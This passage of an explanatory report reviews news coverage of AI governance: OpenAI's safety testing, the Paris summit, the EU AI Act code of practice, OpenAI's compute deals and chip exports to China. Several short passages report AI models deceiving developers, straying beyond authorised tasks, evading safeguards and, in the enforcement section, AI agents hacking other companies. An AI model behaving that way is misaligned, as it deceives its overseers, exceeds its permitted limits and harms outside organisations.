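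Several experts also praised the revision for its clearer risk categories and its attention to models that copy themselves or evade safeguards. Adler wrote that he was "overall happy" to see the update, which had probably taken a lot of work and was not strictly required. The online assessment *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* approved of the general direction of the safeguards against misuse but found it very unclear how much assurance would be enough.

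### OpenAI's testing since then

In the summer of 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic ran their own safety evaluations on each other's models, including o3, and published the results in August. This was unusual for competitors. But the models were already public, so the exercise has no bearing on how long testers get before a release. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes the voluntary agreements under which US and UK government testers work with the company. The EU's AI Act has since made some testing of the most powerful models a legal duty.

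In 2026 attention shifted to whether OpenAI follows its revised policy. OpenAI is supposed to add protections against a model that reaches the High threshold for cybersecurity, in case the model deceives its developers or works against them during heavy internal use. In July Fortune (2026) reported that some experts doubted whether OpenAI had put these protections in place properly, and it had carried a similar accusation in February. Criddle's story did not cover the risk that a model can do damage inside the company before anyone decides to release it.

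The same month, OpenAI published an account of failures that its pre-release tests had missed. The account fits what the GPT-4 tester told the FT about problems that surface late, although a longer test would not necessarily have caught these failures.

OpenAI's tests have also stopped a release. In September 2026 Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that the company had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to launch in October. Its safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model had fallen short of company standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend. The Journal reported that the model showed more deception and trouble staying within authorised tasks. This is the best evidence that OpenAI won't release just any model to meet a schedule. In November OpenAI wrote in *Managing frontier AI risk* that stricter requirements were slowing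 its releases.

None of this shows how long testers now get. A slower release may give outside testers more days, but OpenAI could equally spend the time retraining a model that failed or building safeguards. Automation has also made the number of days a poorer measure of testing than it was in 2025. Fortune (2026) reported in September that OpenAI was running more experiments per researcher than at any time since it began counting in January 2025, with AI agents doing much of the work. Agents could likewise run far more safety tests in a week than people could when Criddle wrote her story. OpenAI could resolve most of this uncertainty by listing in each system card when every tester got access and to which checkpoint.

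## The Paris summit and the EU code of practice

In April 2025 no law specified how long OpenAI had to test a model before releasing it. Governments were still arguing about how much to demand of AI companies, and the FT covered two of their attempts to decide this. In February the AI Action Summit in Paris ended with a non-binding statement that the US and the UK refused to sign. In July the European Union published its code of practice, a voluntary guide for companies on complying with a binding law.

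### The statement in Paris

France hosted the summit on 10 and 11 February, three weeks after DeepSeek released R1. Britain had started the series in November 2023 at Bletchley Park, where 29 governments signed a declaration on developing AI safely, according to Bird & Bird's *Global superpowers sign agreement on AI safety at Bletchley Park*. That meeting was about safety and had at most 100 attendees from 30 countries. *France's AI Action Summit*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes how France brought together more than 1,000 participants from over 100 countries, mostly to discuss adopting AI and investing in it. President Emmanuel Macron announced €109 billion of investment in France.

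The final statement, which the Prime Minister of Canada published in full, lists six priorities: access to AI, trustworthiness, innovation, jobs, the environment and international cooperation. Signatories made few commitments that anyone could check. Some launched a platform for public-interest AI, and all welcomed an observatory of AI's energy use and agreed that AI's effects on work should be studied. On safety, they praised the earlier summits and noted the voluntary commitments made there, but added no new ones. Fifty-eight countries signed, including China, India and Germany, as did the EU and the African Union Commission.

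The Future of Life Institute had urged countries not to sign because it found the text vague and unambitious. Dario Amodei of Anthropic called the summit a "missed opportunity".

The FT treated the summit chiefly as a quarrel between allies in its main story, reposted by Unique Tokens as *US and UK refuse to sign summit declaration on AI*. The story opens with the US and the UK refusing to join a declaration meant to ensure that AI is "safe, secure and trustworthy". Those words come from the end of a list of seven adjectives in one of the declaration's six priorities, so a reader who stopped there would think the two countries had turned down a safety agreement. The story later quotes the whole list, explains that the commitments were non-binding, and covers the rivalry with China, DeepSeek's recent success and about €200 billion of planned European investment.

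The FT gave most space to the speech by JD Vance, the US vice-president. Vance warned Europe against "overly precautionary" rules and argued that excessive regulation could kill the industry "just as it's taking off". He promised that the most powerful AI systems would be built in the US with American chips, and told other countries not to make AI deals with authoritarian regimes, by which he plainly meant China. According to RUSI's *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?*, he also told delegates he had not come to talk about AI safety. He left before Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, replied.

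### Why Britain and America stayed out

A UK government spokesperson told the FT that the statement lacked "enough practical clarity on global governance" and did too little to address "harder questions around national security", implying that the text was too weak. In the same story, a person close to the government suggested that the wording was "too restrictive", which is nearly the opposite complaint, and the FT did not reconcile the two.

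Downing Street denied following Washington. "This isn't about the US," a spokesperson said in the BBC's *UK and US refuse to sign international AI declaration*. The government said it agreed with much of the text, and Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, found it difficult to tell which part the government disliked. The security explanation fits Britain's decision, within days, to rename its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. But the statement was not binding, so a wish for stronger wording on security is an odd reason to reject it. *Paris AI summit signals pivot from safety to adoption*, an analysis by the law firm Pinsent Masons, suggested trade as a possible explanation, because the government hoped to gain from Donald Trump's new trade policy while repairing relations with the EU.

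The Law Gazette noted that the US gave no official reason for refusing to sign. An official from a country that signed told the FT that the language on multilateralism had put the Americans off. RUSI cites an earlier Times report that Washington had insisted the statement not mention existential risk, AI's environmental impact or the United Nations. The final text mentions the last two but not existential risk, so if the Times was right, the US refused even though one of its three demands was met. Britain's official objection, by contrast, was to what the statement left out.

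### Lobbying over the code

The EU's AI Act has been in force since August 2024 and applies in stages. The stage that began on 2 August 2025 covers general-purpose AI models, meaning models that can perform many different tasks, such as those behind ChatGPT. The Act describes their makers' duties only broadly, so the European Commission's AI Office had 13 independent experts write a code of practice with the details.

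Industry disliked the early drafts of the code. In the week of the Paris summit, Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's technology chief, told the FT that the Commission would ease some of the tougher reporting requirements. Meyer (2025) noted in *Europe refuses to delay Meta and Apple antitrust decisions* that Virkkunen attributed this to Europe's own wish to cut red tape, not to American pressure. Some easing was reasonable because the second draft went well beyond the Act, for example by making companies work out how many of a model's parameters are active when it generates an answer.

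The FT then reported that Meta was leading the campaign against the AI Act. The story, by Barbara Moens, Hannah Murphy and Michael Acton, cited people familiar with the strategy, according to TipRanks. Virkkunen told the FT that Europe was "fully committed to enforce our rules". Harici's *Silicon Valley challenges EU tech regulations with Trump’s support* paraphrases the FT as reporting that lobbyists thought they could water down the EU's application of the Act. PYMNTS's *Tech Giants Push Back at a Crucial Time* credits the FT with reporting that Meta would not sign the code, which was not yet final.

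Later evidence supports the FT's account. Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate lobbying, quotes in *Coded for Privileged Access* a confidential paper from early 2025 in which Meta called the second draft "regulatory overreach". Meta's Joel Kaplan had publicly called the requirements "unworkable and technically infeasible", according to Nover in *Silicon Valley and Washington push back against Europe*. On 18 July, Meta formally refused to sign. Kaplan cited legal uncertainty and measures that he thought went far beyond the Act, as Bloomberg reported in *Meta Says It Won’t Sign EU’s AI Code, Calling It Overreach* (2025).

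By March, critics were also attacking the code as too weak. The FT first reported a letter to Virkkunen from current and former lawmakers who had helped shape the Act, and Fortune (2025) printed it in full. They objected to changes in which risks companies had to look for. The first draft required the makers of the most powerful models to treat large-scale disinformation as a serious risk. The second referred more generally to large-scale manipulation, such as election interference. The third listed risks to democracy and fundamental rights as "additional risks that providers may choose to assess". The lawmakers called it "dangerous, undemocratic" to narrow a law through a code of practice.

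The AI Office missed its May deadline. On 3 July, 46 chief executives of European companies, including Airbus, BNP Paribas and Mistral, asked Brussels for a two-year pause. The pause would cover general-purpose models as well as high-risk systems, which are uses of AI in fields such as hiring, policing and medical devices. Caroli and Uuk (2025), in *EU Rules for General Purpose AI Model Developers Are Ready*, pointed out that Mistral's chief executive had said three months earlier that regulation was not Europe's problem. They also argued that a delay would penalise companies that had already prepared. Both had a stake, since Laura Caroli had worked on the Act in the European Parliament and Risto Uuk's employer, the Future of Life Institute, had helped draft the code.

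The Commission refused the pause, according to King & Spalding's *No ‘Stop the Clock’ For the EU AI Act* (2025), and published the code on 10 July. The Financial Times' *EU pushes ahead with AI code of practice*, available in English on the FT's Chinese site, was mainly about Brussels resisting pressure from companies and the US government, but it also reported complaints from the European Parliament and civil society groups that the drafts had grown weaker.

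### What the code asks of companies

The code has three chapters. Every maker of a general-purpose model can use the transparency chapter to document how the model works and what data went into it. They can also use the copyright chapter to set up a policy for respecting EU copyright law. The safety and security chapter is only for makers of models with "systemic risk", which the Act defines by a model's impact on the EU economy or its foreseeable large-scale harm to health, safety, security, rights or society.

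Because nobody can measure such harm in advance, the Act uses computing power as a stand-in. It presumes that a model poses systemic risk if training it took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (single calculations). Uuk estimated in early 2025 that this covered 10 to 15 models. DeepSeek's V3 was probably not among them. Its training took 2.788 million GPU-hours, so each chip would have had to average about 10^15 operations a second to reach the threshold, well above the usual rate for such chips in training. A developer that needs less computing power can therefore make a strong model without triggering the presumption. The Commission can still designate such a model as a systemic risk if its scientific advisers recommend it.

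Makers of models with systemic risk must look for ways their models could cause large-scale harm, and reduce the risks they find. Their tests must include adversarial testing, or red-teaming, and they must report the results to the AI Office. Under the code, they also keep a written framework for managing these risks and update it as their models change. King & Spalding list external audits among the measures. After release, companies keep monitoring their models and give external evaluators access to the most capable ones. Signatories thus commit to outside scrutiny, which OpenAI had allowed voluntarily when it let outside groups test o3.

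The FT noted that the code leaves companies "some leeway in identifying risks". A company is unlikely to test for a danger it has not listed. A fixed list, however, would miss risks from model abilities that nobody foresaw when writing it. The lawmakers had asked that companies be free to add risks but not to drop those to democracy and fundamental rights.

The Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade body whose members include many large technology companies, told the FT that the code imposed "a disproportionate burden" and left signatories worse off than non-signatories. However, non-signatories have the same legal duties and must find another way to show that they meet them. The European Commission also promised to focus on whether signatories follow the code, which makes enforcement more predictable for them. The association's point still has some merit, because a company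 that signs gives the AI Office a detailed list of promises to check.

Most large developers signed the code. It had 26 signatories in August 2025, according to Newswav's *Some 26 tech companies sign up to EU Commission's AI Code*, and 21 by September 2026, according to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. The 21 include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral, but not Meta or DeepSeek. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, so it has to show in other ways that it meets its transparency and copyright duties. Google signed despite warning that the code risked slowing AI in Europe, according to Chatham House's *The EU’s new AI code of practice has its critics* (2025).

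### Did Brussels pause the AI Act?

On 7 November 2025 the FT reported that the Commission was about to weaken the Act. Nolan (2025) writes in *EU considers weakening landmark AI Act* that the FT had seen a draft of the changes and interviewed an official. The Irish Times' licensed reprint, *EU set to water down landmark AI Act* (2025), begins with the Commission "proposing a pause to parts" of the law, but later in the article officials caution that the draft could still change before 19 November, when the Commission was to adopt it.

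A Commission spokesperson told the FT that "various options are being considered" and that the EU remained "fully behind the AI Act and its objectives". The Commission also confirmed that "a reflection" on delays was under way, according to The Express Tribune's *EU considers delay to landmark AI Act amid US, industry pressure* (2025). Neither statement contradicted the FT, but they marked a change from July, when, according to TechInformed, the Commission had insisted that the deadlines were legally binding.

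The draft the FT reported on would have given companies that broke the high-risk rules a year's grace. The package of 19 November would instead delay the rules until the Commission confirmed that companies had the means to comply with them, as Mondaq explains. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* gives December 2027 as the latest start date, 16 months after the original one in August 2026.

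Reuters (2026) reported that EU governments and the Parliament reached a provisional deal on 7 May 2026 after nine hours of talks, and that critics accused Europe of caving in to Big Tech. The amending law took effect on 27 July, six days before the high-risk rules were due to apply. It replaced the conditional start with fixed dates. The table compares the FT's report with White & Case's summary of the final law, *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*.

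| Subject | Draft reported by the FT | Law since July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| High-risk systems | One-year grace period for companies in breach | Main duties start on 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for those in regulated products |
| Generative AI already on the market | One-year pause | Four months, until 2 December 2026, to watermark output |
| Transparency rules | No fines until August 2027 | Most rules apply from 2 August 2026 |
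| Enforcement | More centralised in the AI Office | AI Office also supervises some AI systems, including those in very large online platforms |

The FT was right that a delay was coming and that the AI Office would gain power. Its one-year figure was too low for stand-alone high-risk systems and too high for watermarking. The newspaper could not have foreseen everything that governments and the Parliament would negotiate. They also made parts of the law stricter by banning AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or intimate images of people without their consent. According to the Slovenian regulator AKOS, those bans start on 2 December 2026.

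The story is less convincing on why Brussels changed course. It mainly credits big technology companies and the Trump administration, and a senior EU official did tell the FT that Brussels had been "engaging" with Washington about adjustments. But companies also lacked many of the technical standards they needed to comply with the high-risk rules, which the article does not mention. Some of these standards were still unfinished in July 2026. Lobbying and unfinished standards both pushed towards a delay, and the public evidence does not show how much each contributed.

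### The duties in force in December 2026

The changes left the duties on general-purpose models in place. Their makers have had to comply since August 2025, but the Commission gained the power to investigate them, order corrections and impose fines only on 2 August 2026, as Soares (2026) explains in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*. The Commission can now require makers of all these models to document them, publish a summary of the training data and have a copyright policy, with some exemptions for open-source models. It can also require makers of models with systemic risk to test for large-scale harm, reduce the risks and report to the AI Office.

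Models that were on the market before 2 August 2025, such as OpenAI's o3 (released in April 2025), are an exception. Their makers have until August 2027 to comply.

The AI Office can demand documents and get access to a model to run its own evaluation. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to WSGR Data Advisor (2026). Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reports that the Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. The Office may have too few staff for this work. Lawfare cites a report by the think tank Pour Demain that found the Office's planned staff and budget inadequate and recommended at least 160 staff for general-purpose models by 2030.

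In October, Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) described the first serious case under the AI Act. Constantin (2026) reported in *'AI must remain under human direction'* that the AI Office was examining OpenAI and Anthropic after their AI agents had hacked other companies, and that lawyers disputed whether the Act covered such incidents. The companies have an obvious defence, since the Act regulates models placed on the EU market and these incidents began inside their own labs. Bloomberg reported that formal investigations could open in December, but Stanciuc (2026) reported in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* that on 6 December the Commission was still assessing the two companies' replies.

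## OpenAI's spending commitments and the chip trade with China

Even the largest fine under the AI Act would be small compared with what OpenAI has agreed to spend on computing. On 7 October 2025, Tabby Kinder and George Hammond reported in the FT that OpenAI had signed about $1 trillion of deals that year for computing power from the chipmakers Nvidia and AMD and the cloud companies Oracle and CoreWeave.

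### The $1 trillion calculation

The industry measures data centres by the electricity they draw. Slashdot's *OpenAI's Computing Deals Top $1 Trillion* (2025) quotes the FT's opening paragraphs, which put the deals at more than 20 gigawatts over a decade, roughly the output of 20 nuclear reactors. OpenAI's executives estimated that a gigawatt of capacity cost about $50 billion to deploy, so 20 gigawatts would cost about $1 trillion. OpenAI's yearly revenue was then about $13 billion, according to OODA Loop. Spread evenly over ten years, the deals would cost nearly eight times that much each year.

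This is an estimate of what the capacity costs to build, not what OpenAI will pay. When Oracle supplies a data centre, Oracle and its partners pay for construction, and OpenAI pays for the computing power once it is available.

The word "signed" is a bigger problem because OpenAI (2025) had announced the Nvidia deal as a letter of intent, with the details still to be settled. That deal accounted for 10 of the roughly 20 gigawatts, so about half of the trillion depended on an agreement that either side could still change.

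Gil Luria, an analyst at the investment bank DA Davidson, told the FT that OpenAI was "in no position to make any of these commitments". The Decoder's *OpenAI has now signed $1 trillion worth of AI infrastructure contracts* adds that the company could lose about $10 billion that year. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had said the day before that becoming profitable was "not in my top-10 concerns".

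### How a circular deal works

In a circular deal, a supplier finances or invests in its own customer. Nvidia planned to invest up to $100 billion in OpenAI in stages, starting with $10 billion, according to Outlook Business' *Nvidia may invest up to $100 billion to build OpenAI data-centre*.

For each gigawatt, Nvidia would pay OpenAI about $10 billion in exchange for shares, and OpenAI would put the money towards a data centre costing about $50 billion. Much of that cost is chips from Nvidia, so Nvidia would get back more than its $10 billion as revenue. LongPort, summarising a later FT story, puts the chip purchases at $350 billion for the whole deal, or $35 billion a gigawatt. OpenAI would have to find the other $40 billion for each gigawatt elsewhere, so the deal was only partly circular. The technology analyst Benedict Evans called it vendor finance (Evans (2025), in *12 October 2025*).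 Vendor finance is common, and carmakers also lend to their customers, but they have the car as security.

OpenAI's deal with AMD lets it acquire a stake in its supplier. OpenAI agreed to deploy 6 gigawatts of AMD's chips, and AMD gave it a warrant to buy up to 160 million AMD shares at one cent each (OpenAI, 2025). That is about a tenth of the company for $1.6 million. OpenAI receives the shares in batches as it buys more chips, provided AMD's share price also reaches certain targets. If the orders push up AMD's share price, OpenAI can sell its shares and use the money to pay for the chips.

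Such deals can make demand look stronger than it is. Nvidia records a sale to OpenAI the same way whether the money came from ChatGPT subscribers or from Nvidia itself. Investors see rising sales and bid up the shares, and lenders become more willing to finance the next data centre. Oracle's market value rose by $244 billion just on the announcement of its OpenAI deal, and AMD's shares gained nearly 24% in a day after its own announcement. The deals also concentrate risk, because if OpenAI ran out of money, Nvidia would lose a big customer and its investment at the same time.

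### How OpenAI planned to pay

On 15 October, the FT reported OpenAI's five-year plan for meeting its pledges. *OpenAI makes five-year plan to meet $1 trillion spending pledges, FT reports* (Dey, 2025) lists new sources of revenue, debt partnerships and further fundraising. OpenAI hoped to earn more from shopping tools, video, AI agents and custom products for governments and businesses. It was also considering selling computing power to others, even though it had complained of not having enough.

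On 26 October the FT reported that Altman and a few senior executives had negotiated the chip deals, by then worth up to $1.5 trillion, with almost no outside advisers. UNN's *OpenAI signed multi-year deals with Nvidia and Oracle for $1.5 trillion* notes criticism of the missing financial terms. The team wanted to secure the chips first and settle the financial and legal details later. The totals are less reliable as a result, because a contract can't be priced exactly until its terms are set.

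In November the FT added up the borrowing behind OpenAI's plans, in a story the Irish Times reprinted in full as *OpenAI partners amass $100bn debt pile to fund its ambitions*. SoftBank, Oracle and CoreWeave had borrowed at least $30 billion to invest in OpenAI or build for it. The investment group Blue Owl, the developer Crusoe and similar companies relied on OpenAI deals to service another $28 billion of debt. Banks were discussing lending a further $38 billion to Oracle and the data centre builder Vantage. The total is $96 billion, but two fifths of it was still under negotiation. The FT left out borrowing that companies had not explicitly tied to OpenAI, so the true figure may have been higher.

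OpenAI itself had borrowed almost nothing and had not drawn on its $4 billion credit line. A senior executive described the strategy as a question: "How does [OpenAI] leverage other people's balance sheets?" In its reply, OpenAI did not dispute the figures and said that a shortage of computing power was the biggest constraint on its growth. Most of the partners declined to comment.

Many of the loans went to special-purpose vehicles (SPVs), companies set up to hold a single project. Blue Owl and Crusoe created one for OpenAI's first US data centre, in Abilene, Texas. The SPV borrowed about $10 billion from JPMorgan to pay for construction. Oracle leases the site for 17 years, and the SPV repays the loan from Oracle's rent. Oracle needs OpenAI to keep buying the computing power.

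The SPV is the borrower, so JPMorgan has no claim on Blue Owl or Crusoe. A sponsor may also be able to leave such a loan out of its own accounts, depending on how much control it has over the SPV and how much of any loss it would bear. But this arrangement doesn't remove the risk. If Oracle stopped paying, JPMorgan would get the land and a very large data centre designed for one kind of tenant, probably at a time when owners of similar buildings were also looking for tenants.

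### What changed in 2026

At the end of January the Wall Street Journal reported that Nvidia's plan to invest $100 billion in OpenAI had stalled. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, told reporters that it was "never a commitment". Wu and Lichtenberg (2026), in *Pledge to invest $100 billion in OpenAI was ‘never a commitment’*, also quote him calling reports that he was unhappy with OpenAI "nonsense". The FT then reported that Nvidia was close to investing $30 billion instead, in an ordinary funding round. Nvidia declined to comment, according to Reuters' *Nvidia $30 Billion OpenAI Investment to Replace Larger Long-Term Deal* (2026).

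Nvidia continued to support OpenAI by offering to guarantee the financing of a 10-gigawatt data centre in Ohio, so lenders could turn to Nvidia if the borrower failed to pay. In August it cut the proposed guarantee from as much as $250 billion to less than $120 billion, which would cover only the first half of the site, according to Patrizio (2026) in *Nvidia scales back financing guarantee for OpenAI data center*. Even the smaller guarantee exceeds the investment Nvidia had abandoned, though Nvidia would pay nothing unless the borrower defaulted. AMD agreed to invest up to $5 billion in Anthropic, which will buy up to 2 gigawatts of AMD's chips (*Anthropic, OpenAI Fight for Compute*).

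In February 2026, OpenAI gave investors a lower spending target than before, but the FT later obtained a July presentation with a much higher one, according to Stan's *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn* (2026). Outside estimates also vary. Mark Moerdler of the research firm Bernstein added up the payments due under disclosed contracts, according to 杨's *伯恩斯坦：OpenAI 至 2030 年算力基础设施支出或达 6140 亿美元* (2026). AIStockWire's *OpenAI and Anthropic Account for 89% of $1.57 Trillion* (2026) counted signed contracts at face value. The figures in the table measure different things, so they can't be read as a single trend.

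| Date | Amount | What it counts | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | About $1 trillion | Cost of deploying over 20 gigawatts in a decade | FT |
| November 2025 | $1.4 trillion | Deals signed in 2025, over eight years | FT, in The Irish Times |
| February 2026 | About $600 billion | OpenAI's target for computing by 2030 | Stan |
| July 2026 | About $856 billion | OpenAI's plan for computing and infrastructure, 2026 to 2030 | FT, in Stan |
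| November 2026 | $614 billion | Payments by 2030 under disclosed contracts | Bernstein, in 杨 |
| November 2026 | $730 billion | Signed contracts, including optional amounts | AIStockWire |

Moerdler's estimate supports the main argument in OpenAI's defence. Suppliers usually deliver computing power in batches, and OpenAI pays as each batch comes into use, so a delayed or cancelled data centre would reduce the bill. CoreWeave's contract has a ceiling of $22.4 billion but no guaranteed minimum. Most of OpenAI's contracts have no publicly disclosed cancellation terms, so it is harder to say how much the company could avoid paying. Moerdler expects the payments to peak at $184 billion in 2031.

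Demand has grown too. OpenAI's revenue reached $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, nearly three times the figure a year earlier, according to *OpenAI sees quarterly revenue rise by nearly 50% to $10bn* (Kitson, 2026). Luria's verdict therefore looks less obvious than it did, but spending has also exceeded the plan. In documents described by Fortune (2025), OpenAI expected to burn cash equal to 57% of its revenue in 2026. It is now on track to burn $45 billion, according to The Information's *OpenAI Expects Cash Burn to Surge to $45 Billion This Year* (2026). That would be about 125% of the roughly $36 billion in revenue that the July presentation forecast for the year.

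### Is it a bubble?

In a bubble, people pay more for assets than the assets will ever earn. Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle had committed more than $3 trillion by late October 2026, according to The Next Web's *Big Tech has now committed more than $3 trillion to the AI build-out* (2026). That total includes leases of up to 30 years and some items unrelated to AI. Nvidia's quarterly revenue doubled in a year to $115.8 billion, and its net profit was $65.3 billion, according to Xinhua's *Nvidia's Q3 revenue surges 103 pct as AI demand drives growth* (2026).

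Nvidia's results show that customers are paying for its chips, but not that they will earn the money back, because Nvidia's revenue is money those customers have invested in the hope of a return. OpenAI's sales are better evidence of whether the investment will pay off, since they come from people and businesses using the models. But those sales would have to grow by about 77% a year for four years to reach the $350 billion OpenAI forecasts for 2030.

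Chip rents are a more direct test, and they started to fall in late 2026. Multi-year rents for some of Nvidia's most advanced chips fell by 30% to 40% within weeks, according to 财联社's *英伟达芯片租赁价据悉暴跌高达40%，“大空头”伯里：恐怕还要跌* (2026), which cites The Information. Brokers said in The Information's *Some AI Developers Are Renting Out Servers They Don’t Need* that some AI start-ups may have rented more servers than they need. Nvidia's shares had lost nearly half their value since October, although rents for its older H100 chips had risen by almost 60% in a year (星島日報's *英偉達股價腰斬 舊款芯片租金反升六成* (2026)). Elon Musk, whose company SpaceX had cut its prices for small clusters of chips, said prices for large ones were still rising.

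A few weeks of falling chip rents can't settle the question. Part of the fall came from new US export controls, which left sellers with chips that they had to place in the American market. If rents keep falling, the first companies in trouble will probably be those that borrowed at high rates to buy chips and rent them out. Moerdler thinks these specialists are more exposed than the big cloud companies, according to EconoTimes' *Analyst Sees Limited Near-Term Contract Risk for OpenAI's Cloud Providers* (2026).

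### The FT's reports on chips for China

US export controls limit which advanced chips may be sold to China. In July 2025 the FT reported that at least $1 billion of restricted Nvidia chips had reached China in the three months after the Trump administration tightened the controls. Its reporters had examined dozens of sales contracts and company filings and spoken to people with direct knowledge of the deals. Demand was particularly high for the B200, one of Nvidia's best chips. Nvidia replied that it had no evidence of chips being diverted, and that building data centres from smuggled products made no technical or economic sense.

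In December 2025 the US Justice Department described a smuggling network that had exported or tried to export at least $160 million of Nvidia's H100 and H200 chips, and a Texas company pleaded guilty. The case confirms that smugglers worked on a large scale, but it can't confirm the FT's figure of $1 billion because it mostly concerns an earlier period and older chips.

In August 2025 the FT reported that Nvidia and AMD had agreed to give the US government 15% of their revenue from certain chips sold in China, in return for export licences. The chips were Nvidia's H20 and AMD's MI308, weaker models that complied with earlier limits. President Trump confirmed the arrangement the next day and said he had first asked for 20%. Lawyers questioned whether it amounted to a tax on exports, which the US constitution forbids. The deal also weakened the security argument for the controls, since the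 payments don't make the chips any less useful to China's army. In December Trump said he would allow sales of the more powerful H200 for a 25% share.

In September the FT reported that China's internet regulator had told companies including ByteDance and Alibaba to stop testing and ordering the RTX Pro 6000D, a chip Nvidia had made for the Chinese market. The story relied on three people with knowledge of the order, which the regulator did not publicly confirm. Huang said he was disappointed, which doesn't quite confirm the story but is hard to explain if it was wrong. The US was already restricting sales of the best chips to China, and Beijing was now turning away some of the weaker ones to push companies towards Chinese suppliers.

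Huang told the FT in November 2025 that "China is going to win the AI race", citing cheaper energy and lighter regulation there. Nvidia did not deny the quotation, but hours later it published a softer statement in which Huang called China "nanoseconds behind America" and said it was vital for America to win. Huang wanted permission to sell chips in China, so his forecast is weak evidence about the race. He resigned as chief executive in November 2026, according to Inquisitr's *Commerce closes loophole letting Chinese firms rent US AI chips* (2026).

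In December 2025 the FT reported that Tencent, one of China's largest technology companies, was using advanced Nvidia chips in Japan through Datasection, a Japanese data centre operator. Unlike smuggling, this was legal, because the controls restricted where chips could go, and these chips stayed in Japan while Tencent used them over the internet. The country where the chips are located makes little difference to training a model.

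### The export rules in late 2026

The US government closed much of this gap a year later, when the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs the controls, announced a rule against getting around them through "remote computing arrangements involving data centers in third countries" (BIS, 2026). The rule confirms that the FT was right about the loophole, but it isn't evidence about Tencent's contract.

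The rule took effect on 19 November 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Suppliers now need a licence to provide advanced chips for a data centre in any country that gives "significant" computing power to Chinese companies, including foreign companies whose ultimate parent is Chinese. An operator in Japan that wanted more of these chips to serve Tencent would therefore probably need a licence.

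The government now also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, because it fears that buyers there will pass the chips on to China. Companies with American headquarters are largely exempt, but their suppliers must report the shipments.

Enforcement is still in dispute. House Democrats have asked for records on Megaspeed, a data centre company in Singapore, to find out whether officials mishandled an investigation into diverted chips, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Tightens AI Chip Access Rules as Lawmakers Probe Megaspeed Case* (2026).
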